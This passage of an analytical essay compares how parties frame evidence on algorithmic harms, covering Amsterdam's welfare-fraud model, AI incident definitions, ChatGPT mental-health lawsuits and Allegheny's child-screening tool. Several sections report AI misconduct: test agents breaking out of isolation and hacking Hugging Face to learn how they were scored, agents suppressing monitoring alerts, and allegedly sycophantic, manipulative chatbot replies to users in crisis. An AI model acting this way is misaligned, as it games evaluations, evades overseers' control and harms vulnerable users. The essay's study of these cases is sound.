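| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's standard) | 137 of 1,000 (14%) | 177 of 1,000 (18%) |
| False positive rate | 137 of 530 (26%) | 177 of 403 (44%) |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 137 of 346 (40%) | 177 of 530 (33%) |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe relied on much the same measure while ProPublica preferred error rates, so Amsterdam broadly sided with ProPublica.

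But the city's standard is easier to meet than an equal false positive rate. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged by the city's standard, but their false positive rate was about 70% higher. If the developers had cut the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, they would have met the city's standard exactly. A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The difference would have remained because the city's staff had judged a smaller share of non-Dutch applications to be in order, and their judgement was one of the things in doubt.

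### How the bias changed direction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

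The developers tried to correct the bias against foreign nationals by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others in training. In an invented set of 200 cases, investigators found problems with 40 of 100 Western nationals and 60 of 100 non-Western nationals. The developers could count each problem case as 1.25 cases if the applicant was Western and 0.83 if not, and do the reverse for cases without problems. Each group would then count as 50 cases with problems and 50 without. If the number of past addresses had helped the model only because it correlated with nationality, it would no longer help. Reweighting doesn't alter anyone's record, and the model doesn't need a new applicant's nationality as an input.

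On the same applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western nationals, as the developers had intended, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The developers had not tried to correct any other bias, so men were still at a disadvantage. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the gap. The share of flags that were wrong also differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before.

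Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole. That claim is stronger than the fairness theorems support, because a poor model can still improve on more than one measure at once.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction.

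| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and its flags were hardly more likely to uncover a real problem than caseworkers' flags had been. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, which would make sense for a model trained mostly on people with problems. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction.

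The evidence from the pilot is weaker than that from the earlier tests. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could compare it only with their earlier performance. The pilot also covered few applications. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 13 such pilots. If there were fewer wrongful flags, chance would be an even more plausible explanation.

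Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform that publishes the city's account, reports that the final evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fair for a difference this size. It also says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it tested the model on the city's outcome data, but the test wasn't fully independent. According to its article *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law kept the city from handing over individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned the totals. When the staff reran parts of their own analysis, they could not fully reproduce their earlier results.

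### What the parties thought was wrong

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model didn't discriminate. He and some colleagues thought they could probably fix this fault, and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Their case had some merit, because the cut-off was easy to change and a larger trial could have established whether the difference between men and women was real.

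The Participation Council, which represented claimants, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to them in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said the members wanted to know whether it would help or disadvantage them. After two more meetings they were still opposed. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It objected to treating a person's year of birth as a sign of risk, to the amount of personal data involved and to the lack of democratic control.

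The city responded by removing age and some other variables. This met the Council's most specific complaint but did not change its mind. De Koning doubted that anything would have won over all its members, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". Schön would have called "emotion" a junk category here, meaning a label for whatever doesn't fit the expert's way of seeing the problem.

The Council objected mainly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which it said made the algorithm "disproportionate". For every 1,000 applicants, software would assess about 970 who had not committed fraud. The fraud rate supports the objection less than it seems to, because Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are probably more common than fraud. Caseworkers also already read every application. The objection therefore depends on whether it is an intrusion for software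 to score an application that an official would read anyway, a question the bias tests did not address.

Some of the opposition came from distrust of the people who would use the scores. Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Some claimants may have trusted the city more than these advocates did. A 2024 draft of Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* summarises the municipality's surveys of people who had applied for welfare, which asked about friendliness, respect and trust in the city but not about algorithms. Between 81% and 93% gave satisfactory marks, although most of those whose applications had failed were dissatisfied overall.

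Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, was informally advising the city on its AI systems. He told officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The widening gap for parents suggests he was right to worry about groups the developers had not tried to protect. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the model would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify this.

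Better results could have answered de Zwart's doubts about usefulness, but not his more basic objection that it is wrong to use data about the past to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained errors and did not forecast behaviour. But it singled out applicants because of what investigators had found about other people with similar details, and his objection applies to that too. He did not oppose all algorithms in welfare, and asked why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Amnesty International has since taken a similar position on risk profiling, calling in June 2026 for a ban on governments' use of algorithms for this purpose, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*.

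Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The word "enormous" overstates the pilot's results. But while de Koning, as project manager, could treat an inconclusive result as a reason to collect more data, Groot Wassink had promised to prevent discrimination and would have had to defend the model in public while the team collected it.

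Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that the city had worked on Smart Check for years but told the council only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and gave it no vote. In her view, the city had followed many careful procedures without deciding as a matter of policy what counts as bias or when profiling is justified. She also asked what else the city could have done with the money, such as hiring people to contact residents in person. The city put the cost at roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, which had approved the project. In April 2024, the council agreed with the decision to stop the project.

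### Would a fair model have been enough?

All these people could accept that Smart Check had failed its trial, because the trial tested only whether the model met the city's own aims. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result and said the risk of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the Council had opposed the pilot. De Koning took the result to mean there was more work to do, while de Zwart saw it as another reason to abandon an idea he already thought was bad.

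If the project team had got its 12 months and produced a model with no measurable bias and far fewer wrongful investigations, de Koning would have had what he wanted, and Groot Wassink could probably have defended it. The Participation Council would have had one fewer objection, but it had asked the city to stop before any test results existed and held to that after the city removed age from the model. De Zwart would still have thought the model illegitimate. The project team and the alderman therefore saw the same problem in the biased errors. The Council and de Zwart objected to those errors too, but correcting them would not have been enough for either.

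The disagreement between de Koning and the Council looks like a conflict of frames. He assumed the city had to pick out suspicious applications and wanted it to do so more fairly. Council members saw the city's suspicion of claimants as a large part of what was wrong with the welfare system. More accurate software would help the city act on that suspicion more efficiently, which he saw as an advantage and they may have seen as a drawback.

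IJmker's complaint was separate, because the city could have put the plan to a vote in 2019 without anyone changing their view of profiling, and the council might well have approved it. Van der Vliet and other advocates also had concerns that Smart Check could not have addressed, such as benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living. The city has limited power over these problems because the Dutch government sets most of the rules. A city spokesperson blamed the national system for creating distrust and obliging municipalities to punish people.

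### Going back to the caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the bias continued after the city stopped the model. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own test, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model had shown the same two biases in the pilot. Berkers added that many of de Zwart's concerns about layers of hidden bias also apply to caseworkers' decisions. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

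This is a strong reply to anyone who opposed Smart Check only because it was biased. The caseworkers' errors were already part of how the city worked, so Groot Wassink did not have to justify them as he did the model's, but they do just as much harm to an applicant who is wrongly investigated. The reply is weaker against the Participation Council, which had never defended the caseworkers. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about the discrimination in the existing system, she said, "But we have always said that." The Council could therefore accept the finding about the caseworkers and still reject the model.

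Her answer is consistent, but it leaves claimants with the existing process, which the Council also considered discriminatory. Until the city changes how it checks applications, either a person or software will choose whom to investigate, and it matters which wrongly selects fewer people. The pilot did not settle this. The Council could fairly reply that the city had spent years trying to correct the software and had made no comparable effort to correct its own procedures.

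Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, according to Pulitzer Center. In the 2024 draft letter, which was to go out in Groot Wassink's name, Gemeente Amsterdam said it could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. It noted that a second person checks every decision on an application, and it announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. This is a sensible way to look for bias, because investigators who examine only the people caseworkers suspect can't tell how often everyone else makes mistakes. Random checks would show whether caseworkers suspect some groups more than those groups' errors justify.

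A note in an earlier draft by Gemeente Amsterdam suggested mentioning the analysis that followed the Smart Check pilot, but the later draft omits it. In December 2024, members of a council committee asked again how the city would prevent bias in welfare applications. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Annotatie voor wethouder Van Buren* (2024), a briefing for another alderman, had only a placeholder for Groot Wassink's answer. As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have published the report or any results from the random checks.

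The Participation Council can't press the city for them, because the city council abolished it in 2024 on a proposal the executive had made on 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The proposal came about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two decisions were connected. Rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) provide for a new advisory council of claimants and organisations that represent them, which may advise the city whether or not officials ask.

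## How are reports of chatbot and agent failures read?

The disputes in New York, Britain and Amsterdam all involved tests whose designers had decided beforehand what to measure. Evidence about chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running software) more often begins with an event. A user dies, or an agent breaks into another company's computers, and someone has to decide afterwards whether AI was involved enough to call it an AI incident. That decision is already partly a diagnosis, because it depends on what the person making it thinks the system caused.

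### Who decides what counts as an incident

As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper counts any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. Other definitions differ, and a hypothetical case shows how much. Suppose someone dies by suicide after months of long conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, and relatives then find replies that seem to have encouraged the person's despair.

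The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, would call this an AI incident. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to someone's health. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Because the person died, the case would also meet the OECD's stricter definition of a serious AI incident.

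The OECD's monitor collects news articles about AI and uses OpenAI's language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If no article connects a death with a chatbot, the monitor won't record it, and if the first article appears when the family sues, the entry may be months late. When the chatbot is ChatGPT, OpenAI's software helps determine whether an OpenAI product was involved in a death. The OECD discloses this, and nothing suggests that it has skewed the results, but few people would consider a human auditor with the same connection independent.

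Under the European Union's AI Act, a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death is a "serious incident". Article 73 obliges companies to report serious incidents, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and access to essential services. General-purpose chatbots don't normally qualify. The duty also hasn't started yet, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates.

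A separate duty already applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet it. A company that establishes or reasonably suspects that its model led to a death must tell the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. For serious harm to someone's mental health, the limit is 15 days. The EU has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The death would be a serious incident in the EU if the company thought its model had probably contributed, so the company is the first to judge its own responsibility.

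The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) shows how difficult that judgement can be, although it covers high-risk systems. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Indirect causes count too, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. But the guidance excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use". A developer might say that it built a general assistant and never expected anyone to rely on it for months as a confidant, and the relatives would probably reply that such use was foreseeable.

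California would almost certainly record nothing under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that gives a user terrible replies isn't obviously out of its developer's control, and one death is far below the threshold. Even 51 similar deaths in separate households would not reach it, because they would not arise from a single incident.

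The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by volunteers, is the easiest for a case to get into. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They don't rule on whether an allegation is true, and the guide warns that "implicated" does not mean the developer broke the law or the system alone was responsible. One detailed news article about the family's lawsuit could be enough for an entry, probably with "allegedly" in the title.

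| Scheme | Who makes the report or entry | Would it include the death? | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Software that sorts news articles | Yes, if the press connects it with the chatbot | AI incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, from December 2027 | Probably not | None |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | Yes, if the provider suspects that its model led to it | Serious incident |
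| California's SB 53 | The developer or a member of the public | Almost certainly not | None |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteer editors, from public sources | Yes, if a source alleges that AI contributed | AI incident |

These differences don't have to reflect a conflict of frames. California's legislators wanted early warning of catastrophes, while the database's editors want a public record of harm, and the same person could support both aims. But the definitions affect what later readers find. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A legislator who relied on that summary could conclude that chatbots had not been linked to any deaths, even though the law never required anyone to report such deaths.

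The categories can also obscure differences between kinds of evidence. The AI Incident Database lists the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police face searches as an incident, with The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) as one of two attached reports. The entry records an audit finding, and the police commissioners say in the article that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case. The database's current guide defines a harm that has yet to occur or be detected as an "issue", which seems the better label here. A count of the database's entries therefore includes a laboratory's error rates alongside deaths and wrongful arrests.

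### What OpenAI estimated

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental health come from a harm disclosure, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these percentages correspond to at least 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Some people may be in both groups, so adding the two numbers could overstate the total.

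OpenAI also gave the figures as shares of messages, 0.05% for suicidal intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). These shares are lower because people in crisis also send messages about other things. For suicidal intent, one user in about 670 sounds like a much bigger problem than one message in 2,000, although both figures describe the same week.

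The estimates rely on signs in what people typed, not on clinical diagnoses. A novelist or a worried friend might write something that looks like a warning sign, while someone hiding a plan may not. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare and hard to measure accurately. When something is this rare, small detection errors change the total a lot.

Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users, or 0.1%, are planning suicide. A method that detects 80% of them will find 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will add about 560,000 people, and the estimate will be 1.2 million, or 0.15%. A method that wrongly flags no one but misses half of those planning suicide could also give 0.15%, and the true number would then be 2.4 million. These error rates are invented, but they show that the figure of 1.2 million could be much too high or much too low.

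Neither estimate measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in a crisis without it, and the percentages don't cover what it replied or what happened next. After consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI separately reported that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The improvement was smaller in expert evaluations, where the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o, but the two ranges may not compare the same versions or conversations.

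A large relative reduction can still leave many bad replies, and OpenAI's tests don't show how many. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. If a model failed 10% of the tests, that would not mean that 120,000 of the 1.2 million people had received a bad answer that week.

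### How the company, clinicians, families and states see the harm

OpenAI describes the problem mainly as unreliable safeguards. Its *Helping people when they need it most* explains that protections can weaken in long conversations and that filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rate it as less serious than it is. OpenAI planned to strengthen the protections, extend them across separate conversations and adjust the filters. If this diagnosis is right, fewer bad replies mean the problem is shrinking.

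Clinicians don't all take the same side, since many of them helped OpenAI with its update. But The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports experts' warnings that chatbots can encourage emotional dependency and reinforce harmful patterns of thought, particularly in people with a history of mental illness. OpenAI estimated that about as many users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT as showed signs of suicidal planning. Better replies might not remove the experts' concern, because a chatbot that always answered kindly and sensibly could still become the only one a lonely person talks to. Tests that score single replies would probably miss this.

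Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT guided their 16-year-old son, Adam, towards his suicide that April. In November, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. These suits trace the cause further back, to the decision to launch the model. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the groups' claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". (A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them too readily.)

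A claim that a company ignored warnings depends little on whether 0.15% or 0.3% of users are at risk. The estimate could still matter, because a company that has counted a million such users a week can hardly say later that it doesn't expect people in crisis to confide in its chatbot. But the estimate is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o, which is the subject of the November suits.

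The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI in early September 2025, about seven weeks before it published the estimates. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that "one child harmed is one too many", according to Beecher Local's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* (2025). On that view, the rarity of such harm is no defence. Hardly any widely used product could meet that standard if taken literally, and it leaves out any users whom the chatbot persuaded to get help. Bonta does not seem to have applied it literally. Later that month he told Bloomberg that he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by what the company had done since the Raines sued.

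Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Altman deceived the public about ChatGPT's safety and put growth ahead of human life. The harms it alleges include suicide, mass shootings, addiction among children and a loss of critical thinking. It also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT at work on a farm and in a family tamale business did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Four of the ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, and two treat ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, also alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific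 protections". No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

| | What is wrong | What caused it | Who is responsible | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some replies to people in distress are unsafe | Safeguards weaken and filters misjudge severity | Not stated directly, but OpenAI undertakes the repairs | Better training and filters |
| Experts who urge caution | Dependency and reinforced harmful thinking | Long reliance on a chatbot, especially by vulnerable people | Not stated | Not stated |
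| The November 2025 suits | A manipulative product harmed users | Early release despite internal warnings | OpenAI and Altman | A judgment against both |
| Florida | A dangerous product that OpenAI advertised as safe | The race for growth and market value | OpenAI and Altman | An end to the practices, and money |

All of these parties would welcome a chatbot that never encouraged anyone to die, so they agree on more of the problem than ProPublica, Northpointe and the opponents of risk scores did. An update that achieved this would give OpenAI what it says it wants and remove the most serious danger that Florida describes. It would not address Florida's complaint about past advertising or the experts' worry about dependency.

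Fixing the filters would not help the people who have already sued over a death or an injury, because they want a court to decide who was responsible. OpenAI could accept their account of the cause and still fix its filters in the same way. A company in court also has an obvious reason to talk about filters rather than about who approved the launch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company, the outside investigators and the state of California all accept that OpenAI's agents did it, but they give different accounts of why.

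OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. This describes the event as a useful warning of greater danger, which suits OpenAI better than Hugging Face, whose servers the agents had entered. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the company's work since then as an effort to address "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour that departs from the developer's instructions or goals. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising such behaviour.

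METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated why the agents had carried out the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored, and stealing the answers seemed to matter less. "Motive" here is an inference from how the agents reasoned and behaved, and it doesn't require them to want things as people do.

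The remedy depends on what the agents were looking for. If they had only been looking for the answers, OpenAI could have dealt with much of the problem by storing them elsewhere. Trying to find out how the scoring works suggests a more general habit, which might appear in any task that an agent treats as graded. Tighter access controls would help contain such a habit, but only a change in how developers train and test the agents could remove it.

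On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). It also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. It wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices.

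METR's finding and California's claim are compatible. The break-in would probably not have happened if the agents had not been inclined to look for the scoring method, or if OpenAI's precautions had been strong enough to stop them, so it makes sense to address both causes. METR and Bonta probably stressed different causes because METR was trying to explain the agents' behaviour, while Bonta needed to identify something that OpenAI should have done.

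In reply to the suit, OpenAI's spokesperson said that California appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. But if every lab had identified the challenge, OpenAI had good reason to expect this kind of trouble, which is close to what California alleges. The state still has to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented this attack, and a court could settle that with evidence about the test environment.

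Other attorneys general attributed the event to a different cause. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, whereas Boone reports that the agent escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The difference matters because a rule against releasing unsafe models would not have prevented an accident during testing, and might even have led to more tests of the same kind.

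The definitions of an incident also give mixed results here. The EU's code covers a model's whole life, including before release, and allows five days to report a serious cyberattack involving the model. California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack without human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause the mass casualties or $1 billion of damage in the law's definition. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to test hacking, so lawyers could argue for or against applying this exception.

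Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing a report that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and a later one that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. European officials have tried to make companies less afraid of reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

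OpenAI, METR and California appear to see the same central problem. All three could accept a solution in which agents don't attack outsiders and test environments contain any that try. California's claims about deceptive promises and profits are separate and would remain even if OpenAI never had another break-in. The dispute gives little support to the idea that different frames divide the parties, since each could accept nearly everything the others have said about the cause without giving up its own position.

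### Agreeing that the risk is low

Two organisations can also give the same verdict for different reasons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed in a risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to give models the aims and limits the company intends.

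A calculation shows why the reason matters. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, training must have left it with harmful tendencies, it must be capable of causing one, and the safeguards must fail to stop it. The overall risk is the product of the chances of each condition, given the ones before it. The percentages in the table are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR uses them.

| | Someone who trusts the training and safeguards | Someone who relies on limited capabilities |
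|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has harmful tendencies | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it is capable of a catastrophe | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 5% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Overall risk if a new model has a 50% chance of being capable enough | 0.05% | 5% |

Both people would call the present risk low, so a survey of their verdicts alone would show complete agreement. But when the company builds a more capable model, the person who trusts the safeguards sees no change in risk, while the person who was relying on the model's limited capabilities thinks the danger has grown a hundredfold. The second person therefore has a strong reason to want money spent today on better safeguards, before the next model arrives, whereas the first might reasonably spend it elsewhere.

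Anthropic and METR were asking the same question, and both would presumably accept strong evidence that the safeguards work, so their disagreement doesn't seem to be one of frames. But such evidence is hard to get. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result from those methods would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

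METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published version would have had more reason than METR to trust the safeguards.

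## Do developers, regulators and affected people differ as groups?

Most of the positions in these disputes come from lawsuits, press statements and official replies, written by people with something to win or defend. People who sue a company or campaign against a police force probably hold stronger views than others in the same situation, so the news may exaggerate the differences between groups. Researchers can check this by questioning people who have not taken a public stand. Several teams have studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One team interviewed the staff who use it, and another retrained the model on the county's data. A third held workshops on similar tools with parents and child welfare workers, mostly from other states.

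### How the tool scores a family

When someone reports a family to the county's Department of Human Services, a call screener gathers information and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect. Staff decide which other reports to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology developed the tool that produces the score. The county deploys the tool and is also the public authority responsible for child welfare.

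The model uses county records, including those on past child welfare reports, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health. It ranks children from 1 to 20 by the estimated chance that a judge will remove them from home within two years. Each score covers about 5% of the cases the designers used for testing. Screeners see one score for the whole family, that of the highest-scoring child, but investigators never see it. If the score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the default is to investigate, though supervisors regularly override it.

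The Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool's score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". But removal from home is an imperfect measure of that harm, because some children who suffer harm stay at home and judges remove others for different reasons. Removal reflects the authorities' conduct as well as the family's, much as the arrests in the COMPAS data partly reflected policing.

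### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, Allegheny County DHS (2024) attributes the original problem to human judgement. Before the county adopted its predictive risk model, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county cites two evaluations of its own data, which estimated that the model had reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 32% and 46%.

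*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares the staff's decisions with those the tool would have produced alone if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent the team corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with that data. The table gives the corrected figures.

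| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, only cases with a default of investigation | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The county compares staff who have the tool with staff who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with the tool on its own. Both conclusions can be true, because a tool that would make more unequal decisions than the staff can still help them, for example by showing a screener that a family is at lower risk than it first appeared.

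A cut-off of 15 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. But the much stricter rule in the last row also produces a wider gap than the staff's decisions did.

The corrected figures support the county less than the evaluations it cites do. The gap fell by only 0.7 points, or about 9%, after the tool arrived, and Cheng and colleagues warn that other policies changed around the same time. The 46% estimate comes from a study that tried to account for such changes by also tracking cases the tool could not have affected. *Better Together?* (2025) reports stronger evidence from a field experiment in child protection, in which access to a risk score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. It suggests that the scores may have led workers to judge low-scoring Black children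 as they judged other low-risk children. The county is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size in Allegheny is uncertain.

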